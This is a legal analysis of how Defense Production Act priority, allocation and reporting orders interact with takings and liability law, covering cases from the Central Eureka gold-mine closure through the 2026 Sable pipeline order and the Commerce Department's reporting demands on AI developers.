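In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close. Gold had little military use, and the board wanted the mines' equipment and materials for other work. It also hoped the miners would move to mining copper and other metals the armed forces needed, although the order didn't require them to. Owners could do only the work needed to keep the mines safe and in repair, and they soon needed permission to dispose of certain equipment. The board lifted the order in mid-1945.

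In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a wartime order shutting down gold mines wasn't a taking. The government hadn't occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of the equipment. The Court considered a temporary wartime restriction on business minor compared with the lives and freedom that other people lose in war without compensation. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought a complete shutdown had the same practical effect on the owners as a seizure.

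*Central Eureka* is especially relevant to the DPA because the War Production Board was using a wartime allocation power. The Office of Legal Counsel describes the DPA as modeled on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, and the 1942 Act let the president allocate materials and facilities in almost the same words as section 101(a). If Commerce told the board maker to stop making video game boards so that its engineers and materials would be free for military work, government lawyers would rely on the case.

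An allotment would be harder still to challenge. If Commerce capped the amount of copper that could go into consumer electronics, each company would keep its copper and could use or sell it for something else. A company that lost money would have to rely on the *Penn Central* factors. Even the owners of mines that were closed for more than two and a half years lost their case in 1958.

*Central Eureka* has some limits. The Court stressed that the closure was temporary and that the country was at war, but the DPA also applies in peacetime. An order that kept a plant idle for many years would raise the question of how much those facts mattered. So would an order that barred a company from using specialized machines and then moved them to a competitor. The government or its chosen user would then have the property, whereas the government did not take possession of the mines in *Central Eureka*.

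### Raisins held back for the government

The order in *Horne* let a committee, mostly of raisin growers and packers, decide how much of each crop to keep off the open market. The committee set the reserve at 47 percent for the 2002–2003 season and 30 percent for the next. It took title to the reserve raisins and could sell them abroad, give them away or dispose of them in other ways. Growers received whatever money was left after the committee's costs, which was less than the raisins had cost to produce in one of the two seasons and nothing in the other.

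The Horne family refused to hand over its reserve raisins, so the government demanded their market value, about $480,000, and a penalty of just over $200,000. The Supreme Court found a physical taking because growers had lost the right to possess, use and sell the reserve raisins, so the family didn't have to pay.

The Court acknowledged that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much, but treated it differently because, under the Constitution, how the government pursues its goal matters as well as the result. An allotment is therefore much safer for the government than an order that transfers goods, even if both cost the company the same amount.

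A set-aside falls in between. If Commerce tells the board maker to reserve 1,000 finished boards, they sit in a warehouse like the raisins, and the company can't sell them to anyone else. But the company still owns them, and a rated order may never arrive. In the silk case, the Court of Claims dated the taking from the duty to sell, not from the earlier restrictions on the silk. By that reasoning, a company probably can't claim a physical taking while it is only waiting for orders, though a long enough wait might support a regulatory taking claim.

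A set-aside of future capacity is less like the taking in *Horne*. The government can't carry away next month's machine time as it could a crop, and the company keeps control of its factory. If the time goes unused, the company suffers a real loss, but the government receives no goods. *Central Eureka* seems the closer precedent.

### Does *Horne* undermine *Morrisdale*?

The board maker that had to sell to a drone manufacturer would want a court to follow *Horne*, because an official chose specific goods, ended the company's right to keep them, and gave them to someone else. It doesn't help the government that a private company received the boards. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a physical taking when California gave union organizers access to private farms, and it said the rule is the same whether the government takes property for itself or for others.

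Holmes's reasoning in *Morrisdale* is also weaker today. He relied partly on the lack of any promise to pay, but *Jacobs* later made such a promise unnecessary. His suggestion that a company refuse to obey is poor advice when willful refusal is a crime. It also fits poorly with the modern rule that owners usually can't block a taking for public use if they can sue for compensation afterward.

The government would answer that Morrisdale sold its coal and kept the money, whereas the raisin growers in *Horne* surrendered title to a committee and might receive nothing. Morrisdale's complaint was about price, and under the price-control cases an owner generally has no right to more than the lawful market price. The Lever Act's prices applied to coal producers generally. On this view, *Morrisdale* concerns the regulation of sales between private parties, and *Horne* did not change the law on that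 subject.

The government also has a procedural advantage because the Supreme Court has never overruled *Morrisdale*. Lower courts must follow a Supreme Court decision that directly applies, even if later cases have weakened its reasoning. A trial judge who could not distinguish *Morrisdale* would have to dismiss the board maker's claim, and the company would need to take the case to the Supreme Court.

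The company has the better argument if the goods already existed, the order named the buyer, and the price was below what the goods would otherwise have sold for. *Morrisdale* did not involve a general ban on federal price controls like the DPA's, so a court today couldn't so easily treat an official price as the market price. The argument is much weaker for future production, or for an order that only gives one class of customers first choice.

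Even if the company won, it might recover less than it expects, because just compensation is based on market value rather than the price in the lost contract. If comparable boards were selling for $430, the company would recover $30 on each of the 10,000 boards it had to sell at $400, or $300,000. It would recover the $500,000 it lost on the carmaker's contract only if it could show that the market price was $450.

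### The order to restart a California pipeline

The most important modern dispute over an allocation order involves Sable Offshore, which asked for the order. Sable owns the Santa Ynez Unit, an oil field in federal waters off Santa Barbara, and the pipeline that carries its oil inland. The pipeline ruptured in 2015 under a previous owner and remained shut for almost 11 years. A 2020 consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) required the California state fire marshal's approval for any restart. Sable bought the system from ExxonMobil in 2024 and then got into disputes with state agencies over that approval and several others.

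In December 2025 Sable asked the Energy Department for a DPA order requiring the company to operate the field and pipeline. Before acting, the department asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether such an order would override California law, and the office concluded on March 3, 2026 that it would. The office accepted Sable's account of the facts as true because it wasn't in a position to verify it.

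The opinion relied on the priority and allocation powers in section 101(a) and on section 101(c), which lets the president use similar powers to "maximize domestic energy supplies." It concluded that section 101(c) doesn't require a national-defense finding or the scarcity findings in section 101(b), though it requires findings of its own. The office also read the DPA's liability shield, 50 U.S.C. 4557, as protecting Sable from damages under state law and from penalties under the consent decree. It compared this protection to the rule that excuses someone who trespasses to prevent a public disaster. The opinion doesn't discuss whether the government would owe compensation to anyone whose claim the shield defeated.

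Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) on March 13. It directed Sable to immediately start carrying oil from the field to a terminal at Pentland, California. Sable had to accept and perform transport contracts, including future ones, up to the pipeline's capacity. Anyone shipping oil from the field had to use the pipeline ahead of trucks, ships or other pipelines. The order set no price and left the parties to negotiate their own terms. It had no end date, and Sable had to comply until the conditions behind the order eased or the department told it otherwise.

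The Energy Department has its own allocation rules, which list the same three types of order as Commerce's. Wright's order is closest to a directive, but it hardly redirects anything, since it requires Sable to move oil from its own field through its own pipeline. Its main effect was to give Sable a federal instruction to do what state agencies were preventing.

### The suits over the restart

Sable restarted the pipeline within days. On March 23, the California Attorney General asked a federal court to set the order aside in *State of California v. Wright*. The state's parks department also sued Sable for trespass over about four miles of the pipeline that run under Gaviota State Park. According to the complaint, quoted by KEYT, the easement for that stretch expired in 2016 and nobody obtained a new one. Sable disputes that the easement expired, PBS News reported in *California oil fight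 tests state’s right to push back against Washington* (2026).

In May, the Justice Department moved to join the trespass case on Sable's side. On May 28, Judge Stephen Wilson refused to stop the oil while the case continued. According to ELR's summary, *California Department of Parks and Recreation v. Sable Offshore Corp* (2026), he found that the state hadn't shown irreparable harm because the pipeline had operated under the park for nearly 30 years without incident.

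Wilson ruled on the larger dispute on August 19, holding that the DPA order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the onshore pipeline. He refused to shut the pipeline down, reasoning that state vetoes would "neuter the force of the act," according to Legal Newsline, whose report is openly unsympathetic to the state. But he also found that Sable had violated the consent decree by restarting without the fire marshal's approval. He ordered the company to pay California about $1.45 million and replaced the fire marshal with the federal pipeline safety agency from then on.

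The government won on its power to override state law, but the penalty is hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. That opinion, issued before the order, had concluded that the liability shield would protect Sable from this kind of payment.

According to secwatch.observer's automated summary of a Sable securities filing, *Sable Offshore cleared to keep SYPS running; $1.449M penalty, injunctions denied* (2026), the court also declared that the order bars the parks department's trespass claims. This may matter more for compensation than the rest of the ruling, because it concerns an owner's right to remove someone from its land.

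California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Goldberg, the state's opening brief was due September 18 and the federal response October 16. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. It may have to address Judge Dolly Gee's July ruling against Sable in the county permit suit. Lawyers disagree about whether the two decisions conflict, since Gee didn't decide whether the DPA overrides state permitting.

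The DPA's likely expiry on December 11 could complicate the appeal. If Title I lapses, California can argue that an order under it no longer compels Sable to do anything. The liability shield is permanent, so Sable could still invoke it for what it did while the order was in force.

### Whose property the Sable order affects

Sable has almost no takings claim because it requested the order, operates its own pipeline and negotiates its own prices. If oil prices collapsed and the department forced it to keep pumping at a loss, its position would resemble that of the owners of the Craig coal unit. A trucking company that lost the chance to carry the oil would have lost only a business opportunity, which courts don't usually treat as property.

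California objects partly because the order overrides its authority to issue permits and enforce environmental rules. That authority is not property that the federal government has to pay for when it overrides state law. California can therefore lose it without compensation if the order is valid. If the order is invalid, the remedy is to set it aside.

The park land is different. The Fifth Amendment refers to "private property," but the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. 50 Acres of Land* (1984) that it also protects state and local government land condemned by the United States. If the easement expired, the federal order prevents the state from having a private company's pipeline removed from state land. That looks a lot like *Loretto*, where a law required a landlord to allow a cable company's equipment on her property.

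The federal government could respond that it didn't put the pipeline there, that the state agreed to it decades ago, and that the order never mentions the park or grants any right to occupy it. In *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), the Supreme Court found no physical taking when a city limited the rent landlords could charge mobile-home owners, partly because the landlords had chosen to rent to them. But the Court said that a law forcing a landlord never to end a tenancy might be different. According to the parks department, California's permission had a fixed term that ended in 2016. If so, any right to stay after that comes from something other than the state's consent, and since March 2026 the most obvious source has been the order.

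Whether California is owed federal compensation may depend partly on the liability shield. A landowner can ordinarily collect damages from a trespasser, so California might not need anything from the Treasury. If the order shields Sable from those damages, the state loses that remedy and has a stronger case for federal compensation. In *Hercules*, however, the Federal Circuit read the shield narrowly, as covering liability that results from changing the priority of contracts. Wilson wrote that he disagrees with *Hercules* if it means the shield never covers torts such as trespass.

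That disagreement could leave California without payment from either Sable or the United States. A court in California might rule that the shield protects Sable from trespass damages. The state might then seek compensation from the United States in a court that must follow the Federal Circuit. Federal lawyers could argue there that the shield never covered trespass and that the state should have collected from Sable. The state would have a strong answer, since the United States joined the trespass suit to help Sable defeat it.

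Sable doesn't seem to think the DPA order fully solves its land problems. In a letter of June 2, it reportedly asked the Energy Department to consider using eminent domain on three areas. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Oil Pipeline Owner Asks Trump Officials to Seize Miles of California Park* (2026), a press release from an environmental group fighting the restart, lists them as about three miles of state-owned seabed, a large part of Gaviota State Park, and undeveloped private land north of Buellton. In July, Orozco's *Federal defense budget includes a clause to take state land* (2026) reported that the House had approved a defense bill with an amendment calling on the Secretary of Defense to use eminent domain to protect Sable's operations.

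If the government condemned the land, it would openly acquire it and owe its market value. The DPA order leaves open whether the government has to pay. Title I lets officials allocate "facilities," which the Act defines to include buildings, structures and other improvements to land. The pipeline fits that definition, but the ground around it probably doesn't. California can therefore argue that the order gives Sable no right to the land. If a court lets the pipeline stay because of the order, the state will have a good claim that the United States has taken an easement across its park.

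## Losses the contract price does not cover

A rated order can cost people money even if the government pays the supplier a fair price. If a circuit board maker has to fill the Pentagon's order first, a carmaker waiting for its own boards may have to stop an assembly line, and it may sue the board maker for the delay. Years later, people who say the government's equipment injured them may sue the board maker too. The price on the order usually includes nothing for these losses.

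### The customer who loses its place

The leading case on displaced customers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923). In 1917 five business partners sold the makings of a steel plate mill to the Allegheny Steel Company of Pittsburgh. In return they received $500,000 in cash and the right to buy 58,000 tons of steel plate in 1918 at far below the market price. Omnia, which the partners owned, held the right to 18,000 of those tons and had already resold them. Its lawyers valued its discount at $990,000, or $55 a ton.

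In October 1917, before Allegheny had delivered anything, the government requisitioned all the steel plate the company would produce in 1918. Officials told Allegheny not to fill Omnia's contract and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia sued the United States for just compensation.

The Court agreed that Omnia's contract was property and that the government would have to pay if it had taken the contract. But it held that the government had taken only the steel. A contract consists of what each side owes the other, and the government never acquired Omnia's right to make Allegheny deliver at a discount. If Allegheny had refused to hand over the steel, officials would have enforced the requisition law, not the contract. If the government had failed to pay, Allegheny could have claimed just compensation, not the discounted price. The Court wrote that "frustration and appropriation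 are essentially different things." The requisition had only frustrated the contract by making it impossible to perform, much as drafting an employee into the army ends an employment contract.

The Court also worried about cost. The government had taken over railroads, shipyards and the whole output of factories during the war, and on Omnia's theory it would owe money for an "appalling number" of private contracts. The same worry applies to the DPA, because a single rated order can delay several customers' orders.

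The result was harsh for Omnia because the partners had given up most of a steel mill to get the discount. Omnia had also posted $2.37 million in letters of credit, which, according to its lawyers, Allegheny used to buy the raw materials for the government's steel. The opinion doesn't discuss that argument.

Other customers have won when the government took over more of what they had bargained for. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), a wartime shipping agency requisitioned a half-built ship and the materials for finishing it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had taken the buyer's contract rights because it had stepped into the buyer's place. The agency got the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and inspections, and of prices much lower than those at the time of the requisition. In *A. W. Duckett & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1924), the Court held that a company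 leasing a pier was entitled to compensation after the government took possession of the whole terminal, because the lease was an interest in the pier itself, not just a promise from the owner.

The Federal Circuit still relied on *Omnia* in *NL Industries, Inc. v. The United States* (1988). A company had built an elaborate fleet to carry spent nuclear fuel to a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, but the fleet became useless when President Carter decided not to allow the plant to operate. The court rejected the company's claim because the government had acted against the plant's owner, not against the company.

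Suppose a biotech firm has a one-year contract with a cloud provider for 1,000 AI chips at $2 per chip per hour. The market price rises to $3, and on the first day of the contract a rated order takes up the provider's capacity. Renting the same chips elsewhere would cost the firm an extra $8.76 million over the year (1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $1). Under *Omnia*, the government would owe the firm nothing, because it bought computing time from the provider and never acquired the firm's right to the $2 price.

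The firm would have a stronger claim if it had leased a particular room in a data center and the government moved in, because the room would resemble the pier in *Duckett*. A claim based on a lease of identified machines is less certain, since *Duckett* concerned real estate. Most cloud contracts promise an amount of capacity and let the provider choose the machines, which leaves the customer in Omnia's position. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report of *Brooks-Scanlon*, the ship buyer's lawyers similarly argued that *Omnia* had involved no specific steel plate.

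The firm could also rely on *Brooks-Scanlon* if officials took over its contract, used up its prepaid hours and paid the provider only $2 for the rest. Officials can easily avoid such a claim by placing a new order at the provider's current price. The firm loses its chips either way, so it is hard to see why it should recover in only one case. But the courts ask what the government acquired, and a customer with an ordinary service contract will almost never recover.

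### The shield against suits for late delivery

The biotech firm would probably think next of suing the cloud provider. Section 707 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4557) is meant to stop such suits. It protects everyone from damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later declares the order invalid, so a supplier doesn't have to guess whether an order is lawful before obeying it.

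The Act's liability shield, as written in 1950, covered a person's acts resulting from "his compliance." Congress struck out "his" in 1952. A circuit board maker that delivers late because its chip supplier had to fill a rated order first can therefore argue that the shield covers it, even though only the supplier received the order.

The Act's protection from liability covers only the delay that the order caused. Suppose the board maker delivers six weeks late, and its contract with the carmaker charges it $20,000 for each week of delay. If the rated order caused four weeks of the delay and a broken machine caused the other two, the board maker still owes $40,000. The protection also doesn't compensate the board maker for the business it loses if the carmaker switches to another supplier.

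Under *Omnia*, the customer can't recover from the government because its contract wasn't taken, and the shield protects the supplier from the customer's claim because the supplier was obeying an order.

### Late airliners and informal priorities

Ainsworth (1976), writing for the federal appeals court in New Orleans in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, considered whether the shield applies when officials ask for priority without issuing a formal order. Between 1965 and 1968, Eastern agreed to buy nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for about half a billion dollars. Ninety of them arrived late, by a total of 7,426 days. Eastern sued, and Douglas's successor, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the delays on the military buildup for the Vietnam War.

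Formal ratings couldn't explain much of the delay, because commercial airliners had carried the same DO rating as most military aircraft since the Korean War. At the end of 1965, the Defense Department tried to have the airliners' rating removed. The airlines and manufacturers objected, and the department backed down on the condition that the industry informally put certain military orders first. In July 1966, the director of the Office of Emergency Planning, which oversaw the priority system, approved this arrangement in a letter that soon became public.

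The arrangement was voluntary only in a limited sense. Officials told companies that they would issue a formal directive if an informal request met resistance. Pratt & Whitney, Douglas's only engine supplier, complied so that its commercial work would keep its rating. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that serving Douglas first was in his company's economic interest, but that he believed military orders had to come before any commercial order.

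The trial judge excluded this evidence and told the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay. The jury excused none of the 7,426 days, and the court entered judgment for Eastern for about $24.6 million.

The appeals court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. It held that both the contracts and section 707 excused delays caused by the informal policy. Courts in both world wars had looked for real coercion behind a request, however politely officials worded it, and Congress had wanted officials to try voluntary methods before using their formal powers. If only formal orders counted, a supplier would have to hold out for a directive, instead of helping at once, to avoid liability.

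That is a sensible reading of what Congress wanted, but it stretches the statute's words. Section 707 protects compliance with an "order issued pursuant to" the Act, and the government's published rules gave the airliners equal priority with military work. The court answered that resistance would have been futile, because the officials making the requests could have changed the ratings. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision. Eastern blamed the delay on mismanagement at Douglas, and the court left a new jury to decide how much of it the war had caused.

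A supplier that gets a phone call from the Pentagon today should therefore ask for the rating in writing, which would also help if it later claimed compensation for a taking. Ainsworth treated an informal request as compulsion, but in *American Smelting* the Supreme Court concluded from an exchange of courteous letters that the copper company had made an ordinary contract.

### Agent Orange and the cost of injury suits

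The largest losses from a compelled order may come long after delivery. From 1964 to 1968, the government used the DPA to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide for clearing vegetation in Vietnam, through fixed-price contracts. The military prescribed the formula and told the manufacturers to identify each drum's contents only with an orange band.

The Wm. T. Thompson Company declined to bid to supply Agent Orange, and the government then used the DPA to require it to do so, as Judge Yock recounted in *Wm. T. Thompson Co. v. United States* (1992). The company delivered 333,685 gallons, about 2 percent of all the Agent Orange made for the Vietnam War. Another court had found that in 1967 the government knew much more than Thompson did about the herbicide's dangers to users.

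Veterans began suing the manufacturers in the late 1970s, alleging that dioxin, a toxic contaminant in the herbicide, had made them ill. In May 1984, hours before trial, the companies agreed to settle for $180 million. Hercules, a larger manufacturer, paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million. Thompson said it also spent about $3 million on lawyers, so the litigation cost it roughly $18 per gallon supplied.

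Both companies asked the government to reimburse them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, six to two, in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996).

Chief Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion began with the limits on suing the government over a contract. A company can enforce a promise that officials made expressly or through conduct showing that both sides understood it, but not one that a court would supply only because fairness calls for it. The contracts contained no express promise to cover injury suits, so the companies had to show that the two sides had tacitly agreed to one.

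They first relied on *United States v. Spearin* (1918), in which the Court held that a contractor who follows the government's plans isn't responsible for defects in them. The majority read this as a promise that a contractor can do the job by following the plans, and concluded that the promise didn't extend to claims that outsiders bring after the job is done.

Thompson alone also argued that the government had implicitly agreed to indemnify it, meaning to cover its losses from other people's claims. It based this argument on the compulsion, the detailed specifications and the government's greater knowledge. The majority thought an official was very unlikely to have agreed to this, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from promising money that Congress hasn't appropriated, including through an open-ended promise to pay for injury suits. Congress had also passed separate laws allowing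 indemnities under certain conditions, and these would be largely unnecessary if compulsion and a detailed specification were enough to create one.

Section 707 didn't help the companies because, the majority wrote, it "provides immunity, not indemnity." It can give a company a defense against a lawsuit, but it doesn't require the government to repay a company that loses or settles. On fairness, the majority noted that the veterans themselves couldn't recover from the government for their injuries.

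Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, would have sent the case back for more fact-finding. He thought officials dealing in good faith might well have accepted the risk of defects they knew about and the companies didn't, since a company can't charge for a risk it doesn't know about. The detailed indemnity rules the majority cited mostly dated from after the contracts. The government could also have promised limited indemnity, roughly what insurance would have covered, and paid for it with the premiums it saved.

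Breyer also questioned the limit the majority placed on *Spearin*. If a faulty government specification causes an explosion that destroys the contractor's machinery, the government may have to pay. He asked why it shouldn't also reimburse the contractor for damage the same explosion does to a neighbor's property.

The majority's answer is the safer reading of the rules on government contracts, but it fits Thompson's situation badly. The majority looked for a "meeting of the minds" with a company that had declined to bid and had no right to refuse, so Thompson was in a poor position to bargain over the risk of lawsuits.

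### What *Hercules* left open

A takings claim doesn't depend on agreement, so it might have suited Thompson better. Thompson raised one but abandoned it in the trial court, so the Court in *Hercules* did not decide whether the government can compel production without paying just compensation.

Thompson would still have had trouble winning. It paid the settlement to veterans more than 15 years after its last delivery, and just compensation generally excludes consequential losses of that kind. A better argument would have been that the government underpaid for the herbicide. A willing seller who knew what the government knew about dioxin would have charged more or insisted on insurance. On that theory, the government would owe the extra amount such a seller would have charged in 1967, which might be much less than the cost of the lawsuits. Thompson didn't sue until 1990, so the claim would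 probably have come too late.

*Hercules* also left open whether section 707 protects a supplier from injury suits. In its brief, the Justice Department argued that the section covers only claims by customers whose orders the government displaced or delayed, and the Federal Circuit had taken much the same view. Baker also concludes that the section doesn't cover injury claims, because Congress would have said so if it had meant to override state law on them. Yock noted that the judge who oversaw the veterans' suits would have read the section slightly more broadly, to include injuries caused by rushed production.

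The government has since moved toward a broader reading in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the Sable pipeline. The section's wording supports that reading, since "damages or penalties for any act" isn't limited to contracts. But a supplier would be unwise to depend on it until the appeals courts agree.

Suppliers of military equipment have another defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), four years after the Agent Orange settlement. A manufacturer isn't liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only it knew about. A board maker that builds to a Pentagon design can use this defense. The defense is much less useful to a company that sells the government a standard product of its own design,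 because officials may never have considered the feature that caused the harm.

### What a company can get in writing

A supplier can protect itself most easily in its contracts with commercial customers. The contracts in *Eastern Air Lines* excused delays from "governmental priorities," and the court held that this applied even if the parties could have foreseen them. It held that the general words about causes beyond the manufacturer's control normally covered only unforeseen events. A supplier should therefore name DPA orders expressly, and add informal government requests in case another court disagrees with Ainsworth.

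Customers such as the biotech firm could also negotiate for a refund of prepaid fees and the right to end the contract if a government order displaces them. A refund for computing time that the provider never supplied is arguably not "damages", so section 707 shouldn't prevent it. The provider could much more easily escape a promise to pay for the firm's lost profits.

Protection from injury suits has to come from the government, and after *Hercules* the government has to promise it expressly. A 1958 law, 50 U.S.C. 1431, lets agencies depart from the usual contracting rules to help the national defense, and since 1971 an executive order has set conditions for using it to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. Other laws allow indemnities for some military research and for nuclear accidents. A promise to indemnify that is limited to money the agency already has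 should also be lawful. The standard insurance clause in cost-reimbursement contracts covers some liability to third parties if funds are available, but the Agent Orange contracts were fixed-price.

A company that has to accept a rated order may not get such protection. Section 707 also bans discrimination against rated orders, and the ban covers terms such as indemnities as well as prices. If the board maker doesn't demand an indemnity from its commercial customers, it can't easily demand one from the Pentagon. It could argue that boards for a missile aren't comparable to boards for a car, and charge more to cover the extra insurance. But that only works for dangers it knows about, and Thompson apparently didn't know about the danger it faced.

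A company that requires an indemnity from every customer is in a stronger position, because the indemnity is one of its regular terms. But the contracting officer may have no legal power to agree to an unlimited indemnity, and Commerce can override the company's refusal of the order.

Companies that are free to wait can get much more protection from liability. According to Baker, there were signs during the pandemic that some delayed making protective equipment until Congress confirmed that a law shielding makers of emergency medical products from injury suits covered respirators. A company with a rated order can't hold out, because it can't reject the order solely for lack of an indemnity. It can keep asking for one while it fills the order, but by then the government has little reason to agree.

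## Reporting and testing demands on AI developers

Unlike the makers of Agent Orange, who had a contract price, a company that receives a demand for information under section 705 of the DPA usually gets no payment, but it must still answer. In 2024 the Commerce Department used this power to ask developers of the most advanced AI models how they trained their models, kept them secure and tested them for danger.

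A developer might argue that a reporting or testing demand took the money it spent on answering, the secrets in its answers, and any copy of a model it had to hand over. The money is the weakest basis for a takings claim. The secrets and the copies can support one, depending on what officials promised and what they do with the material.

### What officials can demand under section 705

Section 705 covers "any person," according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, so a company doesn't need a government contract to fall under it. Officials can obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate," in the president's judgment, to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of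 whether US industry can support the national defense.

The president must also issue regulations requiring that, before a demand goes out, someone in authority define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and officials make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

If a company defies a subpoena, the government can get a court order, and defying that order is contempt of court. Willfully refusing a section 705 demand is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as disobeying a Title I order. The government can also seek an injunction under section 706 without posting a bond.

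Section 705 provides payment only for witnesses, who receive the same fees and mileage that courts pay. A company can keep its original records where they are if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees with officials on what the records contain.

A company can also ask for confidential treatment of its answers. Officials then may not publish or disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them is "contrary to the interest of the national defense." Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison.

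The president can end this protection with a determination, and section 705 doesn't require any notice to the company. The section also doesn't clearly stop one agency from sharing a company's answers with another. From 1953 to 1992, a separate paragraph in the section barred disclosure of certain price-control records "either to the public or to another Federal agency." The general clause doesn't have those words, so government lawyers could argue that agencies are free to share all other information.

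### The first AI reports and the proposed rule

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the DPA. It applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models," which are large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report on:

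- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response

Until federal guidance on red-team testing existed, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. It did not require them to run new tests during that period.

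The order set temporary thresholds based on computing power. A model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second, was in a single data center, and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

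The cluster threshold covered sites that could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40 percent the same run would take about 29 days.

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce issued its first demand, a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

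Under the proposed rule, a company would have to notify Commerce every quarter of any covered training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

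The proposal kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized the proposed rule or formally withdrawn it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect AI reports but didn't change section 705. President Obama's 2012 order on the DPA still gives Commerce the power to gather information, so the department could send developers another survey without a new order on AI.

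The DPA's expiry on December 11, 2026 is a bigger obstacle. *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, from the trade association ASA, confirms the date. By its own terms, section 705 lasts for two years after the Act stops being in effect, but the Act's expiry clause doesn't list it among the provisions that survive.

The most likely way to reconcile the two is that officials could keep investigating what happened under the Act, since the extra two years would otherwise be meaningless. A new AI survey would be harder to defend because most of the Act it was supposed to help administer would have expired. Expiry wouldn't protect a company that had already refused a lawful demand, because Section 706 preserves the government's right to prosecute or sue over earlier violations.

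### Did Commerce stretch the Act?

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that section 4.2 of Biden's order went beyond what the DPA allows. According to Mehra, the Act is meant to ensure the country has enough of the goods it needs for defense, and presidents have mostly used it for tangible things in a real crisis. Mehra contrasts this with Biden's order, which required disclosures about a risk that might never materialize. Mehra also objects that some of the order's stated aims, such as labeling AI-generated content and reducing discrimination, have little to do with defense.

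The best reply is the text of section 705, which expressly allows officials to gather information for studies of industry and does not require them to be planning to order goods. Mehra accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" the reporting requirements from this section. Moreover, the aims about discrimination and labeling come from the order's general opening, not from section 4.2, which refers to national defense and critical infrastructure.

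When Commerce proposed the rule, it said that manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. It argued that the government therefore needed to know how many US companies could build advanced models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. The government also wanted to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, so that it could decide whether the defense industry needed investment to counter them.

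Commerce's case is convincing for a count of companies and clusters, and for questions about reliability and security. It is weaker for test results on whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Those results are important for a government to have, but they help officials decide whether to regulate a model more than they show what industry can produce. The quarterly schedule could also be challenged, since a survey looks more like a study than permanent reporting does. Even so, "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" is broad language, and a court would probably have upheld most of the questions.

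Republicans had called the reporting requirements in Biden's order "overreach." Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, observes that the order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't reach AI at all. But the power to collect information under Title VII doesn't prove that officials can compel a sale under Title I.

Winning this argument would let a developer avoid answering, but it wouldn't bring the developer any money.

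### The cost of answering

Commerce estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with its proposed rule. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, which would cost around $67,000 at $200 an hour. That is trivial for a developer with a training run large enough to report.

Higher compliance costs probably wouldn't be a taking either. In *Hurtado v. United States* (1973), the government had jailed witnesses to make sure they would testify and paid them $1 a day before trial. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a taking, because people have a public duty to give evidence even when it costs them a great deal. That duty applies less directly to an industry survey than to a criminal trial, but the witnesses in *Hurtado* also lost much more than the staff time a survey takes.

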